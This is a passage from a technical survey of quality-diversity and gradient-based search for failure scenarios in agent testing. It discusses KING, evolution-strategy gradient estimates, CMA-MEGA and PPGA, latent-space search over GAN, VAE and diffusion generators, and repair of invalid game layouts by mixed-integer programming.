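Driving tests avoid several of these difficulties. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) searched for collisions in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that doesn't supply the necessary gradients. They replaced its physics with a kinematic bicycle model, a short differentiable formula that computes a car's next position, heading and speed from its steering and acceleration. The formula doesn't describe what happens when cars touch, but this doesn't matter because the run ends at the first collision.

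The scenario parameters are the steering and acceleration of every other car at every time step. The search minimizes the average distance between the tested car and the other car that stays closest to it, instead of using a yes-or-no record of collisions. Penalties keep the other cars on the road and away from one another.

A change in another car's steering affects this distance in two ways. It moves that car, and it changes what the tested car observes and therefore how the tested car drives. KING computes only the first effect, treating the tested car's driving as fixed from the last run. It then adjusts the other car's steering and runs the scenario again, with the tested car free to react. Ignoring the second effect makes the gradient inexact, but KING no longer has to differentiate the tested agent or the camera images, so it also works on an agent that uses CARLA's cameras and laser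 scanner.

KING caused collisions with a success rate 20% higher than that of black-box optimization. For one agent, every link was differentiable, so Hanselmann and colleagues could compare KING with the complete gradient. The complete gradient did worse for the same computing time because it took much longer to compute. They suspect that the complete gradient will matter more for agents that are harder to defeat. This seems likely, because KING's assumption that the agent's driving stays unchanged is less accurate for an agent that reliably evades other cars.

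KING also checked whether each collision was avoidable, by having a rule-based expert drive the same scenario. The expert had information that the tested agent lacked, so its success shows that a safe path existed but not that the agent could have known about it. Training the agent on the expert's solutions reduced its collisions, both in new KING scenarios and in hand-written ones.

Other driving tests get gradients from learned models of traffic. Strive, which appeared at about the same time as KING, adjusts the input of such a model and uses a differentiable stand-in for the tested planner. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic in many small steps, and steers them with the gradient of a reward for dangerous situations. *LD-Scene* (2025), which still uses Strive as a baseline, also generates traffic by diffusion, and a language model writes the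 code that guides it.

KING has no measures or archive, so it is not a DQD method. Some useful measures would be easy to add, such as the other car's speed or its angle to the tested car at the closest approach, because they depend only on quantities the bicycle model already computes. CMA-MEGA could then branch along their gradients, although these gradients, like KING's, would contain an error because they ignore the tested car's reaction.

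## What if the simulator gives no gradients?

KING could use gradients because a short formula approximated CARLA's physics accurately enough. Often no such formula is available, but a search can still estimate gradients by running the simulator many times. Two ways to do this come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Evolution strategies use only the final score of each run, while actor-critic methods also use what happened at every time step.

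### Evolution strategies

CMA-ES is itself an evolution strategy, but the gradient-estimating kind is simpler. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train game players and simulated robots. Applied to a scenario θ, it works like this:

1. Draw λ random lists ε₁ to ε_λ, with one standard normal number per parameter.
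2. Run the scenario θ + σεᵢ for each of them and record its score.
3. Average the perturbations, weighted by their scores:

∇f(θ) ≈ (1/λσ) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ.

Perturbations that led to high scores get more weight, so the average tends to point towards higher scores. Replacing f with a measure gives that measure's gradient. The objective and all the measures use the same λ runs, so adding measures requires no extra runs.

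The plain formula is very noisy. If every layout takes about 60 seconds, the sum is mostly random lists multiplied by 60, which take many samples to cancel out. Salimans and colleagues therefore ran the perturbations in mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, so the common 60 seconds cancels exactly. They also replaced the scores with ranks to stop a single extreme run from dominating the average.

Estimating gradients from ranks can fail in a failure search when runs tie. If all the runs time out, a simple sort puts them in an arbitrary order, and the estimated gradient points in a random direction. CMA-MEGA scales every gradient to length 1, so this random estimate would count as much as a real gradient. Giving tied runs the same rank avoids the problem.

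### Bias from blurring

The formula estimates the gradient of a blurred copy of f, whose value at θ is the average of f(θ + σε) over all perturbations. This helps where f has jumps. Suppose moving a package along a line makes f jump from 0 to 10 at some point. The true gradient is zero on both sides. With σ = 1 cm, the blurred objective has a slope of 2.4 per centimetre 1 cm from the jump, so the search can follow the slope to the jump. At 3 cm the slope is only 0.04, and there is an 87% chance that none of 100 perturbations crosses the jump, which makes the estimate zero.

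Blurring the objective also nearly erases failures that occur only in regions much smaller than σ, so the gradient leads the search toward failures that survive small changes to the scenario. Those may matter most in practice, but finding the narrow ones requires a smaller σ.

A smaller σ makes random errors worse, however, because the estimate divides differences in score by σ. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, quantify this for finite differences, a method that changes one parameter at a time and needs n runs besides the one at θ. The error of its gradient is at most

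√n (Lσ/2 + 2e/σ),

where e is the largest possible error in a score and L limits how quickly the true gradient changes. The first term grows with σ and the second shrinks, so the best choice is σ = 2√(e/L). The formula assumes that f is smooth apart from the errors, so it doesn't cover the jump in the example.

### How many runs an accurate estimate needs

Even if the scores have no errors, the estimate varies because the perturbations are chosen at random. If f is linear in n parameters, an estimate from N mirrored pairs has a typical error of √((n + 1)/N) times the length of the true gradient. With 100 runs, or 50 pairs, the typical error is 37% of the gradient's length for the six parameters of the package test and 4.5 times its length for 1,000 parameters.

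Such an estimate is still useful. A step along it raises f by about 22% as much as an equally long step along the exact gradient with 1,000 parameters, and by about 5% as much with 20,000. In both cases, this is about seven times the increase from a typical random step. As the number of parameters grows, the advantage of a 100-run estimate over a random step levels off at a factor of √50, or about seven, while that of an exact gradient keeps growing.

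Finite differences need fewer runs than random perturbations to estimate a gradient accurately. Berahas and colleagues prove that the number of random perturbations needed for comparable accuracy also grows at least in proportion to n, and their simulations show that random perturbations need considerably more runs. They see no advantage to random perturbations in standard optimizers, but say the randomness might help with some kinds of noise. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that making the perturbations depend on one another, so that they spread more evenly over the possible directions, reduces the variance.

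In evolution strategies, the random perturbations add no more variance in a long run than in a short one. Salimans and colleagues contrast this with basic policy gradients, which add randomness to every action and whose variance grows almost in proportion to the number of time steps. Evolution strategies therefore suit scenarios in which a package's starting position determines what goes wrong a minute later.

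### Critics

Actor-critic methods train an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action a in a state s. Here the policy π is a neural network with weights φ. A second network, the critic, learns to predict Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The critic shows how a slightly different action would change the expected reward, and the policy network shows how its weights would have to change to produce that action. Multiplying the two gives the gradient:

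∇f(φ) ≈ average over states of ∇φπ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a), at a = π(s).

TD3, a widely used method of this kind, stores earlier experience and trains two critics on it. For each stored step, the target is the reward received plus the lower of the two critics' predictions of future reward, which keeps the critics from overestimating it. A trained critic can supply a gradient for any policy without another run of the simulator, but an error in Q can move the policy in the wrong direction.

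A critic needs a score that is a sum of rewards, each depending on the current state and action. Many measures have no obvious equivalent sum, such as the highest probability that a robot assigned to a wrong package during a run.

### Four walking robots

*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) describes two variants of CMA-MEGA that use estimated gradients. CMA-MEGA (ES) estimates all gradients with evolution strategies. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) estimates the objective's gradient with a TD3 critic and the measures' gradients with evolution strategies. Both variants then branch along these gradients, as the original CMA-MEGA does.

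The task was to find varied walking policies for four simulated robots, each controlled by a network with about 20,000 weights. The objective mainly rewarded forward speed, and the measures were the share of time that each foot touched the ground. The archives had between 1,024 and 1,296 cells. Every run had a million evaluations of one rollout each. Each iteration used 100 evaluations on perturbed policies to estimate the gradient and 100 on candidates for the archive, so a run had 5,000 iterations.

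The main competitor was PGA-MAP-Elites, which combines MAP-Elites with TD3. It makes half of its new policies with the line operator and the other half by improving random elites with ten gradient steps each from the critic. Another baseline, ME-ES, uses evolution strategies to follow either the objective or novelty. The table gives average QD-scores over five trials, in millions.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
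|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 1.65 | 4.49 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 1.48 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1.67 | 4.76 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| ME-ES | 0.54 | 2.30 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.42 | 4.18 | 1.84 | 0.45 |

PGA-MAP-Elites had the highest average on every robot. CMA-MEGA (ES) was significantly worse than PGA-MAP-Elites on Hopper and Walker. It didn't significantly beat plain MAP-Elites on any robot, and on Hopper it was significantly worse. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) did not differ significantly from PGA-MAP-Elites on any robot, but Tjanaka and colleagues expect more trials to show that it is worse on two. It also improved more slowly. On Hopper, it needed 400,000 evaluations to reach a QD-score of 1.5 million, while PGA-MAP-Elites needed 100,000.

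With exact gradients, CMA-MEGA had far outperformed a method modelled on PGA-MAP-Elites. Tjanaka and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. These archives are easy to fill because a robot can stand still and lift its feet in different patterns, and every method except ME-ES covered at least 96% of the cells. The remaining challenge is to make each policy walk fast. PGA-MAP-Elites took five million gradient steps on the objective per run, while the CMA-MEGA variants computed only 5,000 gradients. ME-ES was limited by submitting only one policy to the archive for every 200 evaluations.

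The critic probably helped on Hopper and Walker because the rewards include small bonuses designed for methods like TD3. In earlier work, evolution strategies collected the bonus for staying upright by making the robot stand still.

MAP-Elites looks better in the table than it should. Its best Hopper policy had a recorded score of 2,648, but when the researchers watched it, it took a few hops and fell over. When they ran every elite ten more times, the average shortfall from the recorded score was significantly larger for MAP-Elites than for either CMA-MEGA variant on all four robots.

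A follow-up, *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), varied the split between gradient steps and random changes. PGA-MAP-Elites performed well across a wide range of proportions as long as it used both.

### PPGA and its successors

*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for evolution strategies by putting the measures in a form that reinforcement learning can handle. For example, the share of time that a foot touches the ground depends on the whole run, but contact at a given moment depends only on the current state. The paper's algorithm, PPGA, rewards the policy for each moment of contact, which should also raise the share.

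PPGA builds on CMA-MAEGA. It makes one copy of the current policy for the objective and one for each measure, then briefly trains each copy on its own reward with PPO, a method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. The change in each copy's weights serves as the gradient for its objective or measure. PPGA then trains the current policy for several more steps on the mixture of objective and measures expected to improve the archive most. Batra and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with a related method, xNES, because the step size of CMA-ES grew out of control. They suspect that its step-size rule doesn't work well with such noisy scores and a constantly changing archive.

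On a simulated humanoid, PPGA's best policy scored more than four times as high as the best policy from any other method in the main comparison. In an experiment with a coarse archive of 100 cells, PPGA filled 99% of the cells when it used the measures' gradients and 32% when it didn't, but its best policy was equally good in both cases.

PPGA failed on the humanoid when TD3 replaced PPO, although coverage reached 100%. The step size had exploded, producing near-random policies that landed in distant cells by chance.

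When Batra and colleagues re-evaluated every elite 50 times, PPGA still had the best single policy on all four robots but led in QD-score on only two. PPGA also needs many simulator runs. Each iteration tests 300 policies for ten rollouts each, on top of PPO's training runs, so a budget of 10,000 rollouts would run out during the fourth iteration.

Recent papers still search for policies. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) proposes searching the inputs of a pretrained model that generates whole policies. It also describes DCG-ME, in which the critic takes the desired measures as an extra input, so its gradient can both improve a policy and push it towards a chosen part of the archive. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*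 (2026) also use reinforcement learning to train varied agents.

### From policies to scenarios

All of these studies search for better or more varied agents by changing the agent itself. A scenario search keeps the tested agent fixed and changes its surroundings, which makes critics much less useful. A critic's gradient reaches the policy's weights through the agent's actions. The position of a package or the curvature of a road is not an action, so the formula above gives no gradient for it.

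The critic does take the state as an input, and the state may include the package's position, so one could differentiate Q with respect to that position at the start of the run. The gradient would be close to meaningless if the critic was trained on a single layout, because it would have no data on what happens in others. A critic trained on many layouts is in effect a surrogate model of the simulator, which is what Bhatt and colleagues used to get their gradients.

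Critics fit better when the scenario contains another agent that learns. If a neural network drives the other cars in a traffic test, their steering is an action, and a critic can learn how that steering affects the tested car. The reward would be higher when the tested car does worse. The critic would make the other cars better at causing failures, but it would not improve the layout of the road.

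Evolution strategies work the same way in each of these cases. They can handle any continuous parameter and any measure the simulator can return, so they are the general option for scenarios.

### What an estimated gradient costs

Estimating gradients from perturbations takes extra simulator runs. The table compares ways of using 10,000 evaluations when each estimate takes 100 of them. CMA-ME and the last two rows use 37 archive candidates per iteration, as in the earlier benchmarks. The last row instead uses finite differences for the package test, where six extra runs are enough.

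| Method | Evaluations per iteration | Iterations | Archive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ME | 37 | 270 | 10,000 |
| CMA-MEGA (ES), 100 candidates | 200 | 50 | 5,000 |
| CMA-MEGA (ES), 37 candidates | 137 | 73 | 2,700 |
| CMA-MEGA, finite differences | 43 | 232 | 8,600 |

CMA-MEGA (ES) therefore evaluates between half and almost three quarters fewer candidates. At two minutes per evaluation, one gradient estimate for the package test would take more than three hours on a single machine. The perturbed runs are independent, so a hundred machines could finish them in two minutes.

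Tjanaka and colleagues did not offer the perturbed policies to the archive. A tester could offer the perturbed scenarios, since the simulator has already returned f and m for them. This would bring the number of candidates back to 10,000, but half of them would be scattered at random around the same few points.

CMA-ME also gets a search direction from its runs without needing extra ones. It moves its centre to a weighted average of the best samples, which is very similar to the evolution strategies update with archive improvement as the score. Nikolaidis cites earlier work showing that CMA-ES approximates a natural gradient, which takes the shape of the cloud of samples into account. A separate gradient estimate that takes 100 runs is therefore worthwhile only if it is more useful than what CMA-ME would have learned from the same runs.

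With few parameters, an estimated gradient probably can't do much better than the best of many random steps. In six dimensions, the best of 100 random steps raises f by about 84% as much as an exact gradient step of the same length, and a step along a gradient estimated from 100 runs raises it by about 94% as much. With up to 100 parameters, finite differences need at most 100 runs, so they are the better choice if the simulator is smooth and gives the same result each time.

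Estimating gradients could become worthwhile when CMA-ME has too little data to learn its covariance matrix. For n parameters, the matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 21 for the package test and about 10,000 for 140 parameters. In a search with 10,000 evaluations, an estimated gradient could therefore start to be worth the evaluations it uses somewhere above 100 parameters. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure may be much higher. The diagonal version of CMA-MAE, for example, has only n entries to learn. The number of parameters can also overstate the difficulty. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a model every input twice doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

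Having many parameters is not enough to make gradients from evolution strategies useful. On the walking robots, with 20,000 weights, these gradients gave no significant advantage over plain MAP-Elites because the archive was easy to fill anyway. They are more likely to help in a test with hundreds of parameters and strong distortion. A long road described by many points might be such a test, if the measures depend on all of its curves together.

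## Why search a generative model's latent space?

In most of the agent tests so far, a person chose which scenario parameters to vary, such as the positions of packages or the sideways shifts in a user's path. A more detailed scenario needs many more numbers, and most combinations of them make no sense. For example, a short scene from Super Mario Bros is a grid of 16 by 56 tiles, and each tile can have one of 17 types. That allows more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ scenes, nearly all of them meaningless.

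A generative model can replace these parameters with better ones. It is a neural network trained on examples to produce new things that resemble them. Its decoder turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a scene, a road or an image. The search varies this code, and the latent space is the set of all possible codes.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder against a second network, which learns to tell the decoder's output from real examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the decoder together with an encoder, which turns each example x into a small cloud of codes, q(z|x). Training maximizes

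E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from its code z. The second term is a penalty that grows as the cloud departs from a standard normal distribution. The penalty packs the clouds of different examples closely together, so a code between two examples usually also decodes to something sensible. Diffusion models are a third common kind of generative model.

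The code is often much shorter than the scenario. The Mario scene needs only 32 numbers. The code is also continuous, so CMA-ME can search it. CMA-ME can't search the tiles directly, because there is no small step from a pipe to a gap. At each position in the scene, the decoder scores every tile type and places the one with the highest score. Very small changes to the code may therefore leave the scene unchanged, but larger ones change it tile by tile. Most codes drawn from a standard normal distribution also decode to something that looks like the training data, so the search uses fewer of its evaluations on jumbled scenes.

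### The search loop

Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, introduced the name latent space illumination (LSI) for quality-diversity search over latent codes. With CMA-ME, one turn works like this:

1. An emitter draws a code from its Gaussian cloud.
2. The decoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the code into a scenario.
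3. The simulator runs the agent in the scenario.
4. The program computes f and m from the scenario and the run.
5. The archive stores or rejects the code, and the emitter updates its cloud.

The archive and the emitters handle only codes, so the quality-diversity algorithm needs no changes. A tester can choose new measures and search the same model again. The alternative is a conditional model, which takes the desired measure values as an extra input. Fontaine and colleagues point out that such a model needs retraining for each new set of measures, and that its output may still not have the requested values.

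### Mario scenes from 32 numbers

Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN on 15 original levels from a Mario research framework. The objective was the share of a scene's width completed by an A* agent that had won a Mario competition in 2009. The search therefore looked for playable scenes rather than failures.

The study used three sets of measures:

- The first set counts the enemies and the "sky tiles", which are objects above a certain height. Its archive has 151 by 26 cells.
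- The second records whether the agent did each of eight things, such as making a long jump, stomping on an enemy or collecting a coin. This gives 2⁸ = 256 cells.
- The third measures how much the scene's tile patterns differ from those of two human-made scenes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its archive has 60 by 60 cells.

Each algorithm ran for 20 trials per set, with 10,000 evaluations per trial. A trial took about seven hours, or 2.5 seconds per evaluation. CMA-ME used five improvement emitters. The table lists average coverage, then average QD-score.

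| Method | Sky tiles and enemies | Agent's actions | Difference from two scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.1%; 385 | 8.9%; 20.2 | 12.5%; 332 |
| CMA-ES | 8.0%; 309 | 8.3%; 19.8 | 7.5%; 211 |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4%; 693 | 8.8%; 20.4 | 15.5%; 486 |
| MAP-Elites with the line operator | 18.9%; 683 | 8.2%; 18.9 | 15.4%; 488 |
| CMA-ME | 21.5%; 777 | 9.4%; 21.6 | 17.4%; 551 |

Random sampling does poorly because it draws codes from the distribution used in training, so it mostly reproduces the mixture of tiles in the original levels. Search is therefore still needed even with a good decoder. CMA-ME does best in every column, but its QD-score is only 12 to 14% above that of MAP-Elites in the first and third columns, a much smaller lead than in Hearthstone. The line operator brings no improvement. It relies on elites having similar parameters, and Fontaine and colleagues found that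 the elites' codes had low similarity.

No algorithm does much better than random sampling when the measures are the agent's actions. Fontaine and colleagues attribute this to the agent, which runs to the right edge as fast as it can and ignores coins and mushrooms. The training levels filled only 20 of the 256 cells, and CMA-ME filled about 24. An earlier search that arranged Mario scenes without a generative model filled about 100 of 256 cells for eight game mechanics. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a decoder trained on 15 levels may make some kinds of play hard to reach.

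Many of the scenes were not fully playable. The agent finished the scene in 76% of the filled cells in CMA-ME's archive for sky tiles and enemies, and in 64% of those in its archive for tile patterns. The search was optimizing for scenes the agent could finish, but it found none for the remaining cells. A failure search over the same decoder would favor scenes that the agent doesn't finish.

Fontaine and colleagues also tested whether people perceive the differences that the measures describe. They showed 91 people videos of an agent playing ten scenes from a CMA-ME archive and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how hard each scene would be for a human player. Scenes with more sky tiles and more enemies received higher ratings. With both measures rescaled from 0 to 1, sky tiles had more than four times the effect of enemies (4.35 against 0.94). The researchers attribute this to the agent, which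 mostly ignored enemies. Most participants said they judged difficulty by how often and how far it jumped. In a second study, 86 people rated how similar ten other scenes were to the two human-made ones, and their similarity ratings fell as the measured difference grew. The measures therefore matched the differences people perceived, but nobody played the scenes, and the difficulty ratings partly reflect how this agent plays.

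### Levels from several games

In *Generating and Blending Game Levels via Quality-Diversity in the Latent Space*, Sarkar and Cooper (2021) used VAEs and MAP-Elites instead. They trained one VAE for each of five games and another on a mixture of Super Mario Bros, Kid Icarus and Mega Man. Each training example was a level segment of 16 by 16 tiles. The latent code again had 32 numbers, and longer or shorter codes made no noticeable difference.

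Their version of MAP-Elites makes a new code by taking each number from one of two randomly chosen elites, then changing some of the numbers at random. The objective is how far an A* agent gets, with its jumps adjusted to match the game's. For the mixture, three agents play each segment, one per game, and the best result counts.

After 100,000 generations, the archive for density (how many solid tiles there are) and nonlinearity (how far they depart from a straight line) was 49.6% full for the mixture, 48.3% for Mega Man alone and 14.0% for Mario alone. On these measures, blending added almost no coverage beyond Mega Man alone.

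Another archive shows the advantage of blending. Each of its 512 cells stands for a different combination of nine game elements that a segment can contain, and the search filled 455 of them. Of the 512 cells, 128 require both a Mario pipe and a Mega Man ladder, a combination found in neither game. Only 57 cells stayed empty, so the search filled at least 71 of those 128. However, Sarkar and Cooper ran each setting only once and did not compare the results with a search that works without a VAE.

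They also recorded which of the three agents could finish each segment. A tester could use a similar record to see which scenarios are solvable, but only if the agents have the same abilities, which these three don't because they jump differently.

### Testing a drone and a lane-keeping car

Humeniuk and Khomh (2025), in *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, applied latent search to agent testing. Their method, RILaST, looks for failures in two systems:

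- A drone has to fly straight through a space with up to three boxes, and fails if it comes within 1.5 metres of one. A scenario has 19 numbers, one for the number of boxes and six for the position, size and rotation of each box. A simulation takes four to five minutes.
- A car has to stay in its lane, and fails if more than 85% of it leaves the lane. A scenario is a road described by 17 curvature values, and a simulation takes up to a minute.

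Neither test has a dataset of human-made examples, so RILaST generates its own training data with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and changes the better members of a population. To save compute, it scores scenarios without running the simulator. The drone's score is the length of the path that a standard planner finds around the boxes, and the car's is the sharpest curve in the road. Fifty runs produce 10,000 scenarios that are probably difficult.

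Humeniuk and Khomh then train a VAE on these scenarios and run a second genetic algorithm over its latent codes, this time scoring each decoded scenario in the simulator. In each generation, the algorithm adds 20 new codes to a population of 40, removes near-duplicates and keeps the 40 with the highest scores.

RILaST maximizes a single objective and has no measures or archive, so it is not a quality-diversity algorithm. Only the removal of duplicates and the variety of the training data make the failures it finds differ from one another. Its decoder would also work with MAP-Elites or CMA-ME, but the drone test allowed just 200 evaluations, which could fill only a small archive.

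The paper's abstract reports that RILaST found 3 to 4.6 times more failures than the baselines, but this range doesn't hold for all of them. In the drone test, RILaST found 12.2 times as many failures as random sampling and 4.6 times as many as a genetic algorithm that searched the original 19 numbers. It found only 59% more than AmbieGen, a tool that uses the same low-compute score to decide which scenarios to simulate. TUMB found a third more failures than RILaST, but its failures differed from each other less than half as much on average. In the driving test, RILaST found at least three times as many failures as every other tool, and the variety of failures didn't differ significantly.

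Most of this gain seems to come from the training data. When Humeniuk and Khomh trained the VAE on random scenarios instead of difficult ones, searching its codes had no clear advantage over searching the original numbers in the drone test, but found 71% more failures in the driving test. When they trained it on difficult scenarios, the search found 3.6 and 4.1 times as many failures as the best search of the original numbers. The decoder had learned to produce mostly scenarios with long detours or sharp curves. They did not compare against an ordinary genetic algorithm started from the same 10,000 scenarios, which would show how much the latent space itself contributes.

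A likely reason for the gain is that one number in the code can change many parameters together. In one example, varying a single number gradually turned a left-hand bend into a right-hand bend. This requires a coordinated change to many curvature values, which random changes rarely produce. Shorter codes can't explain the gain, because RILaST's codes are as long as the original lists. Humeniuk and Khomh found that codes could shrink only from 19 numbers to 16 and from 17 to 14 before the VAE began to distort some scenarios noticeably.

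Preparing the decoder also takes time that the baselines did not get. Collecting the difficult scenarios took 4.7 hours for the drone and 0.9 hours for the car, and training took about nine minutes. The drone's 200 simulations take 13 to 17 hours, so preparation adds roughly a third. In the driving test, each tool had two hours, and RILaST's preparation took about one more hour. Even if an extra hour had let the other tools find 50% more failures, RILaST would still have found about twice as many as the best of them. The preparation is needed only once, and the genetic algorithm could do its runs in parallel.

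DDE-Elites (2020) is a related method that, as Sarkar and Cooper describe it, trains a VAE on the elites in a MAP-Elites archive, searches the resulting codes to improve the archive, and repeats the cycle. Humeniuk and Khomh report that the method compressed simulated arms with 20, 200 and 1,000 joints into codes of 10, 32 and 200 numbers.

### Diffusion models have larger codes

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples. To generate something new, it starts from pure random noise and removes a little at a time. It can also take a conditioning vector, a list of numbers that represents a request such as a text prompt. A search can treat the starting noise, the conditioning vector or both as the latent code.

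Some versions of the process add fresh noise at every step, so the same code could decode to a different scenario each time. An archive of codes needs a deterministic version, in which the starting noise and the conditioning vector fix the scenario.

A diffusion model's starting noise is usually as large as its output, or as a compressed version of that output. For the Mario scene, a diffusion model that worked directly on the scores of the tile types would start from 17 × 16 × 56 = 15,232 numbers, whereas the GAN takes 32. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis search a space of similar size in the StyleGAN2 benchmark, where each code has 9,216 numbers. A full covariance matrix for the Mario noise would have 232 million entries, so CMA-ME would need one of the approximations that take less computation.

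Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, ran quality-diversity searches over two image generators. SDXL-Turbo produces an image in one step, while FLUX.1 typically needs 30 to 50. Because the extra steps take more computation, each FLUX.1 search had 400 evaluations, compared with 2,000 for each SDXL-Turbo search. The objective was how well the image matched a text prompt. The measures were 768 numbers from a neural network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity.

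Changing the starting noise directly rarely changes what an image shows, so the new method changes the image partway through the process:

1. Start from the noise of an elite and run the denoising to an intermediate step.
2. Find the directions in which a small change to the half-finished image most affects the network's internal activations.
3. Move the image a random distance along one of the three strongest directions.
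4. Run the steps backwards to obtain the starting noise that leads to the changed image, and use it as the new code.

If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the image, the strongest direction is the unit vector v that maximizes ‖Jv‖². Janmohamed and colleagues approximate this direction because J is too large to compute, and they use the same directions for a batch of new codes. A one-step model has no intermediate image, so they change the noise itself. They also apply the method to conditioning vectors. The derivatives come from the generator alone, so a tester could use this method even with a simulator that provides no gradients. It would favor changes that alter the scenario a lot, whether or not they affect the agent.

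The method also replaces the grid of cells with Dominated Novelty Search, which keeps a fixed number of solutions, here 64. It scores each solution by its average distance, in measure space, to the nearest solutions with a higher f, so a mediocre solution survives if all the better ones are far away. On its own, this rule also kept images that were unusual because they had drifted from the prompt, such as a live turkey where the prompt asked for a roast one. Janmohamed and colleagues fixed this by rejecting every image with f below 0.3. That wouldn't work in a failure search, where a nonsensical scenario may score very high, so the tester would need a separate plausibility check.

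On SDXL-Turbo, the method found an average of 62.7 images per prompt. MAP-Elites filled 6.9 of the 64 cells spread through the 768-dimensional measure space, and CMA-MAE filled 8.3. CMA-MAE's images were often corrupted, and on FLUX.1 it produced dogs for a prompt about a glass of orange juice. These results are only weak evidence against using CMA-MAE on diffusion models in agent tests, because a tester usually picks two or three measures, not 768.

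The new method for changing codes brought a smaller improvement. Janmohamed and colleagues compared the generated images with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the two sets have similar quality and variety. On SDXL-Turbo, the distance was 81.9 for the new method, 91.5 for the line operator, 93.3 for plain Gaussian noise and 100.1 for drawing new starting noise each time. The order was similar on FLUX.1, with 137.6 for the new method, 144.1 for Gaussian noise and 180.0 for new starting noise.

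Janmohamed and colleagues tested only images, leaving other domains to future work. In driving tests, AdvDiffuser steers the denoising steps with a gradient. Searching the starting noise instead would require no gradient from the simulator, but every evaluation would require a full denoising run. For the drone, whose simulations take several minutes, a few seconds of decoding would add little to the total time. For a game scene that takes 2.5 seconds to evaluate, decoding could easily take longer than the simulation.

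## How are invalid scenarios repaired?

A trained decoder can still produce a kitchen that has no pot, or one in which a counter walls off the robot. The team will fail in such a kitchen no matter how well the robot behaves, just as a player will fail an unsolvable game level.

The simplest remedy is rejection, checking each candidate before simulation and discarding it if it breaks a rule. This uses no simulator runs, but it can discard most of the generator's output. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, trained a GAN on 50 human-made levels for a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to reach a key and a door. Only 24.3% of 1,000 generated levels were playable, and about half of those were repeats. At that rate, an emitter that proposes 37 scenarios would have about nine left to rank.

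Another remedy is to make validity the objective, as the Mario search did. Nikolaidis objects that the tester often wants to maximize something else, and that the search still uses many samples on invalid scenarios. In a failure search, maximizing validity conflicts directly with finding failures, because testers usually prove a scenario is valid by showing that an agent can complete it.

Constrained MAP-Elites, the method used for the bullet-hell levels, keeps invalid candidates in a separate population, where they can become ancestors of valid ones. It needs no solver, but it does need a score for how close each invalid candidate is to being valid, and measures to place the candidate in a cell. A program can compute some measures, such as clutter, from any layout, but others, such as the time two cooks spend in each other's way, mean little when the layout makes cooking impossible.

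Repair makes the smallest change to an invalid candidate that satisfies the rules, so every candidate becomes a usable test. When Zhang and colleagues repaired their GAN's levels, all 1,000 were playable and 85.1% were unique. The repaired levels' tile patterns were also closer to those of human-made levels than were the patterns of levels that were playable without repair.

### Repair as an optimization problem

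Zhang and colleagues wrote the repair as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) adapted it to the cooking game Overcooked. Their kitchens have 15 by 10 tiles and eight types of object: human, robot, counter, floor, pot, onion dispenser, dish dispenser and serving point.

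For each tile v and each type of object, the program has a variable that is 1 if the tile holds that object and 0 if it doesn't. The eight variables of a tile must add up to 1, so every tile holds exactly one object. Counting constraints are sums over all tiles. If pᵥ is the variable for a pot on tile v, then

1 ≤ Σ pᵥ ≤ 2

requires one or two pots. Similar constraints apply to the dispensers and serving points, and there must be exactly one human and one robot. The tiles along the edge must hold objects that nobody can walk through.

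Reachability is harder to express, because the program can't list every possible path. It instead treats reachability as a flow that starts at the human's tile and passes between neighbouring tiles. Every floor tile, pot, dispenser and serving point uses up one unit, and so does the robot. On each tile,

supply + inflow = demand + outflow,

and only the human's tile can have a supply. The flow from tile u to a neighbour v must also satisfy

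flow(u, v) ≤ |V|(1 − bᵤ),

where |V| is the number of tiles and bᵤ is 1 if the object on u blocks movement. Flow can therefore enter a pot's tile but not leave it, so the human can reach the pot but not walk through it. If the flow meets every demand, an open path leads from the human to each of these objects.

Finally, the program minimizes the edit distance between the generated kitchen and the repaired one. Each original object either moves to a tile that holds the same type of object in the repaired kitchen, which adds 1 to the distance per step, or disappears, which adds 20. The program also treats floor and counters as objects. New objects add nothing to the distance, because each takes the place of one that moved or disappeared.

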